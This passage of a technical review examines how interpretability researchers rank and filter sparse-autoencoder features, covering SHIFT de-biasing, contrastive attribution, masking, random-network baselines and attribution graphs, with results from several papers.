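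The researchers scored the SAE features using integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and 67 scored above their threshold. They inspected each of the 67 and judged 55 to be irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. They set these to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

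| Classifier | Accuracy on profession (%) | Accuracy on gender (%) | Profession, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features ablated by judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
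| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier's answers matched gender much more often than profession. After the ablation, they matched gender only slightly more often than chance. Ablating the features the researchers chose by judgement worked at least as well as ablating the same number chosen using gender labels. The researchers could not do the same with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. The method does not require knowing the bias in advance, but Marks and colleagues had built the test around gender, so their judgements were not blind.

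The 55 features ranked highly because the classifier relied on them, even though they were irrelevant to the task the researchers had in mind. If the researchers had only hidden them, the list would have contained 12 features that seemed relevant to a person's profession, and a reader would have concluded that the classifier was working as intended. Those 12 features describe the corrected classifier better than the original one.

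### Later tests of SHIFT

A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, found that most of the improvement came from very simple features. Ten of the 55 were in the SAE directly after the model's embedding, the step that turns each token into a vector. The model has not yet combined information across tokens there, so these features can respond only to individual tokens. Ablating only those ten achieved about nine-tenths of the original gain on both measures, raising accuracy on profession to 85.6 percent and the worst group's accuracy to 72.3 percent. Ablating only the other features gave 84 and 58.5 percent.

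The post's simplest alternative used no SAE. It deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and trained a new classifier, which reached 93.7 percent accuracy. SHIFT had worked, but on a problem that deleting a list of words could solve. The result also shows the danger of filtering out surface-pattern features, since a filter would probably have hidden the ten token-level features, which were the most useful ones to find.

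Other researchers have automated the human step. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the person with a language model that decides which high-scoring features are unrelated to the intended task. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, drops the language model to avoid its cost and possible biases. It instead trains a second classifier to predict the unwanted property, such as gender, and ablates the features that contribute most to it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also chose features by their effect on gender accuracy, and reports better results with more specialized SAEs. Choosing features this way requires someone to name the unwanted property and label examples of it, which SHIFT was meant to avoid.

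*SAEBench* measures success by the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Each $A$ is an accuracy on the intended task, and the oracle is a classifier trained without the bias. For the numbers from Marks and colleagues, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Ablating only the ten token-level features gives 0.76.

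*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports much lower scores on the automated test for a widely used Gemma 2 2B SAE, averaging 0.17 with 10 features ablated and 0.35 with 500. The results are not directly comparable, because Marks and colleagues ablated features throughout a smaller model, while the automated test used a single SAE at one layer. Still, the lower scores suggest that the result with the biographies may not carry over easily.

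The automated test is also a poor way to compare SAEs. Chanin applied it to artificial activations built from known features, where a perfect dictionary is available for comparison. With 10 features ablated, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 ablated, SAEs that matched the true features more closely tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.64). Chanin recommends against using the test. These are failures of the test, so they don't undo the improvement that Marks and colleagues measured directly on their classifier.

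*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) provides some evidence from a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. Ablating selected SAE features reduced the model's stereotypes about people's professions, education, race and gender without making it worse at recognizing demographic groups. Features chosen by attribution worked well for stereotypes linking race and gender to professions, while features chosen by correlation worked better for education. The post on token-level features describes other SHIFT-style studies as promising but still "fairly toy", and mentions none that separates flattery from correctness in a model trained to grade answers.

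## Discounting low-level features by comparison

A filter removes a position feature whether or not position affected the behaviour. Comparison methods keep every feature but subtract its score in a second case from its original score. The second case can be another answer to the same prompt, another concept or another network, and this choice largely determines which features fall in the ranking.

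### Subtracting one answer's scores from another's

Contrastive attribution uses an answer that lacks the behaviour as the second case. In the earlier example, the position feature scored 5.0 and the topic feature 2.4 against a baseline of zero. Suppose the researcher scores both features again for a second answer to the same prompt.

| Feature | Answer with the behaviour | Answer without it | Difference |
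|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Topic | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The position feature goes from about twice the topic feature's score to a twentieth of it.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who developed their version at OpenAI, compute scores only on the tokens of the prompt. A language model reads from left to right, so these tokens have the same activations whichever answer follows. If $g_t$ and $g'_t$ are the gradients of the loss for the two answers, the difference for feature $i$ at token $t$ is

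$$-\big((g_t - g'_t) \cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

The feature's activity is the same for both answers, and only the model's sensitivity to it differs. In the example, each unit of the position feature lowers the loss by 0.01 for the first answer and by 0.0098 for the second. Multiplying the difference of 0.0002 by an activity of 5 and by 100 tokens gives 0.1.

Long prompts therefore still favour always-active features. With 2,000 tokens, the position feature's difference would be 2.0, the same as the topic feature's. The average baseline that Dupre la Tour and Mossing use helps because it cuts the position feature's activity from 5 to 0.2 and its total to 0.08. However, scoring only the prompt leaves out the effects of any feature that first becomes active while the model is writing its answer.

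### The OpenAI case studies

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two kinds of misbehaviour. The first was the case described earlier, with 35 pairs of answers from the model trained on inaccurate health information. The second was a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, for which they collected 148 pairs. In each study they averaged each feature's differences over the pairs and kept the 100 features with the largest averages.

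In the first study, nine of the top 15 features had directions close to words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". The researchers don't describe the other six, so some of those could be low-level.

They then steered with each feature as a separate test of whether it caused the misbehavior. They suppressed it in the misbehaving model to see whether the answers improved, and strengthened it in a well-behaved model to see whether the answers got worse. They also steered with random features to measure how much change to expect by chance. In both studies, many of the 100 features had larger effects than that.

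For comparison, Dupre la Tour and Mossing drew up a second list of the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misbehaving model and the well-behaved one. Fewer of these features could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was smaller. These results support attribution over activity differences, but the first list compared attributions for two answers from a single model, so the lists differ in both the measure used and the things compared. They also did not rank features by attribution for the bad answers alone, so their results don't show how many low-level features the subtraction removed.

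The same feature ranked first in both studies. It also steered the well-behaved model towards each kind of misbehaviour more strongly than any other feature on either list, increasing misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. Its nearest words include "screaming", "unacceptable" and "revolt", and it is most active on heated political writing. When the researchers strengthened it, the model wrote aggressive and inflammatory text, so they called it the "provocative" feature.

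Surprisingly, the same feature ranks first on both lists, though flattering a user and giving malicious advice don't seem much alike. The two percentages come from strengthening the feature in a model that was behaving well. Suppressing it in the original model would give stronger evidence about why that model misbehaved. The language model that graded the answers may also have marked some down for their tone. Still, the feature is clearly not low-level, and researchers hope to find results like this at the top of a ranking.

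### Features that both answers need

Suppose a third feature tracks what the user asked for and scores 3.0 for both answers. The difference is zero, so the feature drops to the bottom of the list. But if the estimates are accurate, ablating it would raise the loss on each answer by 3.0, making both about 20 times less likely. A contrastive ranking can explain why the model gave one answer instead of the other, but it leaves out most of what either answer depended on.

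*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same limit in a related technique, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find the components that distinguish the two people, but not those that recognize a political leader or make the answer a country, because both prompts need them equally.

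The researcher can use this limit to choose what to study. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest three comparisons. An Italian version of the prompt isolates where the model represents the language, a prompt about the Louvre isolates the landmark, and asking for the country instead of the city isolates which fact the model retrieves. None of the three picks up a position feature if the prompts line up token by token. To study position, the researcher would move the landmark's name to a different place in the prompt and change nothing else.

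Some low-level features survive even a well-matched comparison. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a number called a logit. For two tokens A and B,

$$\log p(A) - \log p(B) = z_A - z_B$$

where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the logits. A component that adds the same amount to both cancels exactly. But the entropy-regulating features that Sun and colleagues found rescale the logits instead of adding to them. In the earlier example, this narrowed the gap between two tokens from 2.0 to 1.2, an effect of −0.8 on the difference from a signal that favours neither token.

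A high difference can also have more than one cause. The topic feature's 2.0 came from scores of 2.4 and 0.4, but a feature with scores of 0.1 and −1.9, which did almost nothing for the bad answer and mostly worked against the good one, would have the same difference. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a similar false positive, in which an intervention that damages the model lowers the probability of the wrong answer and so appears to favour the right one. They recommend checking the two answers separately. Printing both scores beside the difference would distinguish these cases and also reveal features like the one that scored 3.0 for both answers.

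### When the answers differ in length or format

Low-level features return to the top when the two answers differ in form, such as in length. Suppose the position feature lowers the loss by 0.05 for every token of the answer. If the bad answer has 150 tokens, the good one has 100, and the researcher sums the loss over all tokens, the feature scores 7.5 on the bad answer and 5.0 on the good one. The difference of 2.5 puts it above the topic feature again. Averaging the loss per token removes this particular error, but averaging over more pairs removes it only if the bad answers are shorter about as often as they are longer.

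*reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying models that score answers by how much people would like them. When it copies activations from one answer's run into the other's, it stops at the end of the shorter answer. This keeps positions aligned, but it compares the tenth word of one answer with the tenth word of the other, whatever those words are. It also copies nothing for the extra part of the longer answer, although length may be what the scoring model rewards.

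Another solution is to compare single tokens. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that small language models made on four standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on a correct path. Everything before that token is the same in both cases, so length and format can't differ. They then traced the difference between the two logits back to the input tokens and the model's internal states, without an SAE.

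Few mistakes fitted this scheme. Tan and colleagues included a mistake only if substituting the alternative token corrected the answer and the two logits differed by more than 1.

| Benchmark | Mistakes | With a usable pair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 265 | 20.8 |
| Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0 |
| Mathematics | 91 | 40.7 |
| Writing code | 270 | 19.6 |

That leaves about 196 of 926 mistakes. For three of the benchmarks, attributions to input tokens alone explained most of the usable cases, but many of the mathematical mistakes remained unexplained even after the researchers traced influence through the layers.

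Even this tightly matched comparison did not get rid of low-level entries. Tan and colleagues chose it partly because it removes computation that the two outputs share, but the start-of-text marker and other special tokens often still had disproportionately high scores. Models tend to direct spare attention to these tokens, so the researchers also filtered them out by hand before scaling the other scores.

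One of their examples shows that a punctuation mark can be the right answer. A model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote a comma after a user had forbidden commas. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, as it clearly did in a larger model, but it had no such effect. In the mistakes they could explain, the most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of the input. Such a cause is unlikely to appear at the top of a ranking, because a missing influence has a score near zero.

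The comparison is weakest when the two sets of texts are not matched. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found its candidate features by comparing worked solutions with ordinary web text, which differ in vocabulary and style as well as in reasoning. It then examined 248 features that had passed the token-insertion test. A language model guessed what each feature responded to, wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrased the solutions that had activated it most. None of the 248 features passed these checks. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

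A feature that partly tracks reasoning could fail this test, since the language model had up to ten rounds to find three errors of each kind. But the recurring phrases suggest that the comparison mostly found differences in how people write up solutions. Two answers from one model to the same prompt should differ less in this way, though a model that misbehaves may well do so in a characteristic style.

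### Comparing concepts

A researcher can also compare a concept with several others at once. To find features for five kinds of reasoning, Wang and colleagues ranked each feature by how often it was active on the target kind, minus its highest rate on any other kind or on ordinary text. Subtracting the highest rate is stricter than subtracting the average. Suppose a feature is active on 60 percent of passages about revising a plan, 55 percent of passages about planning and 5 percent of passages of each of the other three kinds. Subtracting the average of the other four leaves 42.5 points, but subtracting the highest leaves only 5. The lower score is correct because the feature responds to plans in general.

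Neither version removes words specific to the target. A detector for "wait" keeps most of its score because the word is rarer in the other kinds of reasoning. This may be why the token-level features did badly on the rewritten passages described earlier.

### Masking out the background

In images, the researcher can remove part of the problem before making the comparison. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, looked for SAE features that represent particular objects in SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates pictures from written prompts. The model drew 25 pictures of each of 20 objects, and a second model marked which patches of each picture contained the object. Baker then averaged each feature's activity over those patches alone. If $\mu_i(c)$ is the average for feature $i$ over pictures of object $c$, and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ is the average over pictures of the other objects, the score is

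$$\frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c) + \delta} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c) + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each fraction is the feature's share of all activity. A feature that takes up the same share on every object scores zero, however active it is.

An earlier method, SAeUron, uses the same score but averages over the whole picture. Suppose bird pictures are 20 percent bird and 80 percent sky, and the other pictures are 30 percent sky. Total activity is 10 on every patch, of which a feather feature contributes 2 on birds and a sky feature contributes 1 on sky. Without the mask, the feather feature scores 0.04 and the sky feature scores 0.08 − 0.03, or 0.05, so the sky feature ranks first. With the mask, the feather feature scores 0.2 and the sky feature scores zero.

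Baker tested the features by using them to remove objects from pictures and to add new ones. The table compares ESSI with Baker's reimplementation of SAeUron, first with the edit strength chosen by trying many values on generated pictures, then with the strength set automatically.

| Measure | SAeUron, search | ESSI, search | SAeUron, automatic | ESSI, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object removed (%) | 93.7 | 82.7 | 72.2 | 67.6 |
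| Other objects still recognizable (%) | 98.3 | 99.5 | 97.8 | 99.0 |
| Average of the two (%) | 96.0 | 91.1 | 85.0 | 83.3 |
| Overall change to the pictures (lower is better) | 15.1 | 10.4 | 14.1 | 9.9 |
| Precision when adding an object (higher is better) | 2.48 | 2.64 | 2.59 | 1.99 |

The unmasked method removed objects better. ESSI did less damage to everything else, which would be expected if it selected fewer background features, but an edit that removes less also usually does less damage. For people, ESSI averaged 51 percent on the first two measures after the search, while SAeUron averaged 87 percent. Leaving every picture unchanged would give about 50 percent.

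These results don't isolate the effect of the mask, because the methods differ in other ways. SAeUron chose the number of features by generating pictures and checking them, while ESSI kept the smallest set that let a simple classifier tell object patches from background almost as well as the full set did. ESSI may have kept too few features for some objects. Running the same method with and without the mask would be a much better test. ESSI's clearest advantage is that finding the features took about 9,000 times fewer arithmetic operations, because it didn't generate pictures during the search. That advantage shrinks to about eightfold if the researcher also searches for the best strength.

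A mask would also hide some of the most important features in an explanation of a classifier, such as the source tag in the horse photographs and DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts, which both lie outside the object. Masking therefore works better for finding a feature for a known object than for finding out what a model relied on. It also doesn't remove low-level features of the object itself, such as a tiger's orange colour.

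### Comparing with an untrained network

Another comparison tests which features exist only because of training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with random numbers with the same average and spread as the originals. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token. A third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

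They then measured how well a language model could explain the features. The model wrote a description of each feature from examples, then judged which passages had the right tokens marked for that description. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs' reconstruction accuracy didn't clearly separate trained from random networks either. The gap in interpretability scores was wider for the smallest model, which fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones.

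A random network can have readable features because its input already has them. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions, but the same few features stay active, so an SAE can find them again. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, and their small simulations suggest that random networks might even make activations sparser.

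They expected the features themselves to differ, and proposed a simple measure of how abstract a feature is. Take the passages where the feature is most active and let $p_v$ be the share of its activity that falls on token $v$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It tended to be lower in the random models and did not rise in this way, so their features mostly remained detectors for one or a few tokens.

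Low entropy is a reasonable sign that a feature is tied to particular tokens, but high entropy doesn't show that a feature is abstract. The control had high entropy throughout because its features fired on tokens with no consistent identity. A position feature would also have high entropy, since any token can be tenth in a text. Heap and colleagues say that entropy does not directly measure abstractness. In a ranking like the one in the flattery example, entropy would flag the full-stop feature but miss the feature for distance from the start of the text.

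Their study compares averages over many features, so it doesn't show which entries in a particular ranking to discount. Subtracting attributions feature by feature would be difficult, because a separate SAE has its own dictionary and a random network doesn't produce the behaviour in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using random networks as a statistical test instead. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found activity related to the people's emotions. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on randomized networks and accepting a finding only if the trained network's result clearly exceeds theirs. Applying this test to probes removed some false findings and made others look much smaller.

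The choice of random network also affects what the comparison tests. Randomizing the whole network tests whether the finding depends on training at all, and randomizing one block tests whether it depends on that block. Partly trained versions can show when during training the finding appeared.

A contrastive ranking would benefit from a similar test. It selects 100 features from two million using only 35 pairs, so some features will score highly by chance. A researcher could randomly swap the good and bad labels within each pair, rank the features again and see how high the best scores get. Steering each feature, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did, takes longer but also tests whether the feature causes the behavior.

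A trained model can use features that training didn't create, so discounting everything found in an untrained network would go too far. The easy feature in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments could be read from the network before training, yet one of the trained network's outputs depended entirely on it. Likewise, the ten most useful features in the test with professors and nurses came straight from the token embeddings.

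### Random parts in the autoencoder

Readable features can come from the SAE as well as from the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested partly random SAEs on a trained language model. In one version the feature directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another they could move only a limited distance from those values. The second version scored close to ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on finding single features that identify a concept (0.69 against 0.72) and on changing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

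That version required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. This still lets a direction tilt by 37 degrees and reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to it, so these SAEs could learn a good deal. With completely fixed directions, the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, but the score for identifying concepts matched an ordinary SAE's in one setting (0.70 for both). With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

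Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43 percent. Real activations may be different, but if SAEs trained on them miss as many rare features, subtraction can't recover those features.

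Small score gaps between trained and partly random SAEs deserve less weight when the scores are noisy. Chanin ran the standard tests five times on one fixed SAE, changing only the random seed. For single runs, a difference in concept-identification scores had to be about 0.035 to be reliable, so a gap of 0.03 could be noise. A difference in interpretability scores had to be only 0.016. In Chanin's training runs, scores on the SHIFT-based test with 500 features ablated fell as training went on, so a barely trained SAE scored higher than a finished one.

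The most reliable test Chanin found was a version of the concept test that uses 113 datasets instead of five. It could detect differences as small as 0.004 on the same SAE, so it would suit a repeat of the comparison with random networks. Even this test had trouble distinguishing close variants of one SAE design.

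## How the choice changes the account of what a model is doing

The same scores can support very different descriptions of a model, depending on which features a researcher removes or discounts. Showing only conceptual features can make a model seem to reason more abstractly than it does. A filtered list would have had this effect in the test with professors and nurses, where the classifier mostly followed gender.

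Showing the raw ranking can cause the opposite error. If complex computation is spread across many weak features, few of them will reach the top of the list, and the model will seem simpler than it is. Similarly, the top two principal components of Lampinen and colleagues' network reflected only the easier of the two features it had learned.

### Two headlines from one list

Suppose a shop allows refunds within 30 days, and its chatbot answers "No" to a customer who asks for one after 31 days. A researcher scores the chatbot's features against a baseline of zero and takes the top 20, whose scores are all positive and add up to 100. The researcher also calculates how much each group of features contributed to the chatbot's preference for "No" over "Yes".

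| Group | Features | Attribution for "No" (%) | Preference for "No" over "Yes" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the text or sentence | 5 | 30 | 2 |
| Punctuation and line breaks | 5 | 22 | 3 |
| Exact words, such as "31" and "days" | 4 | 18 | 35 |
| The refund deadline | 3 | 16 | 40 |
| Complaints and apologies | 3 | 14 | 20 |

The first three groups are low-level and contain 14 of the 20 features and 70 percent of the attribution. A researcher who kept the raw list could write the headline "Chatbot decides refunds by word position and punctuation", because the ten position and punctuation features account for 52 percent of the attribution. After removing the low-level groups, the researcher could instead write "Chatbot checks the refund deadline", because the deadline features account for 16 of the remaining 30 percentage points, or 53 percent.

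The last column gives reason to doubt both headlines. Position and punctuation features supply only 5 percent of the preference for "No", so they explain little of why the chatbot refused. But the filter also removed the exact-word features, which supply 35 percent. The list doesn't show whether the chatbot compares 31 with 30 or has learned that refusals often follow the words "31 days". Changing the email to 29 days and then to 45 would help to distinguish these explanations.

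Both headlines also leave out everything below rank 20. Suppose another 2,000 features score 0.05 each, adding 100 points, and the SAE's reconstruction error adds 50 more. The total is now 250, with 6.4 percent from the deadline features and 40 percent from the weak features. If most of the weak features help to compare the dates, the chatbot reasons more than the raw list suggests. If most of them track spelling, the filtered list is more misleading than the raw one.

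If ablating the deadline features changes the chatbot's answer, the researcher could still claim that the chatbot uses the deadline, but not that it *mostly* uses the deadline, because "mostly" depends on what the researcher left out.

### How attribution graphs work

Researchers make these choices whenever they publish an attribution graph, which traces how features affect each other and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which replaces the model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding the input. In the paper's cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

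The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens and "error nodes", which hold whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the feature's activity and $w_{s \to t}$ is its direct effect per unit. This is attribution with a baseline of zero, which favours always-active features.

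To find a feature's total influence on the output, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. They then add up all the paths from the feature to the output, multiplying the edges along each path. If a feature supplies half the input to a second feature, and that one supplies a fifth of the input to the output, the path has a strength of 0.1. With the scaled edges in a matrix $A$, the sum over paths of every length is

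$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Because influence uses absolute values, a feature that works against the answer counts as much as one that works for it. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. Influence is therefore a fairly good guide to which features matter, but not to whether they are specific to the answer.

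### Pruning by score and selecting by hand

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The default pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they hold about 80 percent of the influence, then keeps the edges that hold about 98 percent of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. They show how the node threshold changes the graph for one prompt:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
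|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, with more weight on influential nodes. Pruned nodes count as errors. Going from 55 to 236 nodes raises completeness by only 0.17, so each of the 181 extra nodes is weak, but together they could still include much of a complex computation.

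A comma feature can raise completeness as much as a feature for a concept. Scores like this can also be higher for transcoders that simply have more active features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on completeness and on the replacement score, a stricter measure that rewards unbroken paths through features. The design with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes this to the design's 452 active features per token, which gave influence more features to pass through than the winner's 360.

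The diagrams in the published case studies are much smaller than the pruned graphs because researchers select nodes by hand after pruning. Ameisen and colleagues say that their diagrams often leave out "'boring' but necessary parts", such as features for "this is a math problem" in prompts about addition. They deliberately did not measure how well the diagrams account for the output, and they leave it to future work to find out how much information the diagrams lose.

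Pruning removes weak features, whatever they represent, and keeps strong low-level ones. Hand selection then tends to remove many of those low-level features, so the finished diagram can lack both the routine part of the computation and the part spread over many weak features.

Grouping partly corrects for this. Researchers merge related nodes into "supernodes", whose effects combine those of their members. For example, when Anthropic's 18-layer research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to "digital" in different forms and contexts. The researchers merged them because only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym. Some grouping is necessary because dictionaries split ideas into many narrow features. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completed twelve test prompts with "during", but no single feature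 was active on all twelve.

Grouping only the conceptual features would bias the account towards them. In the refund example, merging the three deadline features gives them a combined 16 points, more than any single position feature. If the five position features are merged too, their combined entry has 30. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed, so they grouped features by whichever shared property mattered to their claim.

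Grouping can also remove position. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for image-generating diffusion models and sums each feature's effects over all positions, because researchers usually want to know which features take part rather than where. This makes graphs of about 10,000 nodes roughly ten times smaller. But a feature that contributes +3 on the left of an image and −3 on the right has a total of zero, as if it had no effect.

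### Different diagrams of the same skill

The best-known diagram shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it identifies the state on the way to its answer. They also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step path, so the diagram does not establish that the answer comes mainly from identifying the state.

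Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with Gemma 2 2B in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on their open-source version of the method. Their saved diagram has 22 feature nodes, while Birardi and Paulo's graph for a similar prompt had 1,182 features. Hanna and colleagues still kept some grammar features, including a small group labelled "preposition followed by place name".

The number of steps in a diagram also depends on the tool. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer, and the average path length for this prompt fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. A shorter path is easier to follow, but it misdescribes the original model if that model really does pass information through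 a longer chain.

Even the kind of computation a model performs can look different. Graphs of addition contain features that resemble entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors warn in a review that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into separate features. A model that uses trigonometry could then look as if it had memorized a table, even if the researcher reported every feature.

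### What holding attention fixed leaves out

The Anthropic graphs hold each attention pattern fixed at its values on the original prompt. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which attends to earlier tokens and copies information from them. With the patterns fixed, the graph includes what a head copied but not why it attended to that token.

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues wrote that this made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. One of their examples is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally", but not to the fact that "Aunt" came before it. In another example, the model chooses option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It leaves out how the model picked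 the right option, so a reader could easily conclude that the model just copies a letter.

This gap particularly affects position features, since models often use position to determine where to attend. A position feature can direct a head to the previous token, and so change the answer, but the graph doesn't count this effect toward the feature's influence. Someone who sees only its remaining edges may dismiss it as boring. The validation experiments don't correct this, because Ameisen and colleagues held attention fixed in those too. Ordinary gradient scores include effects through attention, although they can underestimate them when attention saturates.

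In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a method for the missing part. Before attention patterns become shares that add up to 1, each head computes a score for every pair of tokens:

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

Here $x_q$ is the activation vector of the attending token, $x_k$ is the activation vector of a token it might attend to, and $W_{QK}$ holds the head's weights. Writing both vectors as sums of SAE features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. If each token has 100 active features, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of tokens. The researchers sort these feature pairs by the size of their contribution to the score. They use a separate calculation to find which heads carried each edge of the graph.

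For the Aunt Sally prompt, the researchers found that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what certain heads could attend to at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice case, the heads attended to "correct answer" features on the right option, and moving these features to another option changed the model's answer. The first graph therefore left out part of what the model was doing.

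In another example, generic features ranked highly without explaining the model's answer. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer received strong input from fairly generic features on the word "banana", such as one for nouns after descriptive words. The cases differed in which heads carried this input. One set of heads responds when the colour fits the fruit, and another when it does not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Neither reporting the noun features nor removing them from the list would have revealed this mechanism.

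Kamath and colleagues say that their method still ignores the effect of position on attention, although they expect it to matter when a text mentions several aunts. Many models also use rotary embeddings, which adjust the attention calculation according to the tokens' positions, so position affects the attention score without appearing in even a complete list of features. The method also does not automatically find why a head ignored other tokens. The MLP effects in its graphs are no longer exactly linear, so they may apply only to the prompt under study.

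Another approach is to simplify the model's own attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections had no effect. Explaining 90 percent of an edge then took, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs. The resulting graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model and not necessarily the original.

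### How current tools treat always-active features

The public tools prune by influence, not by how often a feature is active. In *circuit-tracer*, the user chooses what share of the influence to keep, and Neuronpedia's graph file format has a default threshold based on influence. The saved links to two example graphs by Hanna and colleagues contain a setting called "densityThreshold", with a value of 1. The name suggests that it hides features above a given activation density, in which case a value of 1 hides none. Always-active features therefore seem to stay in these graphs until a person leaves them out of the diagram.

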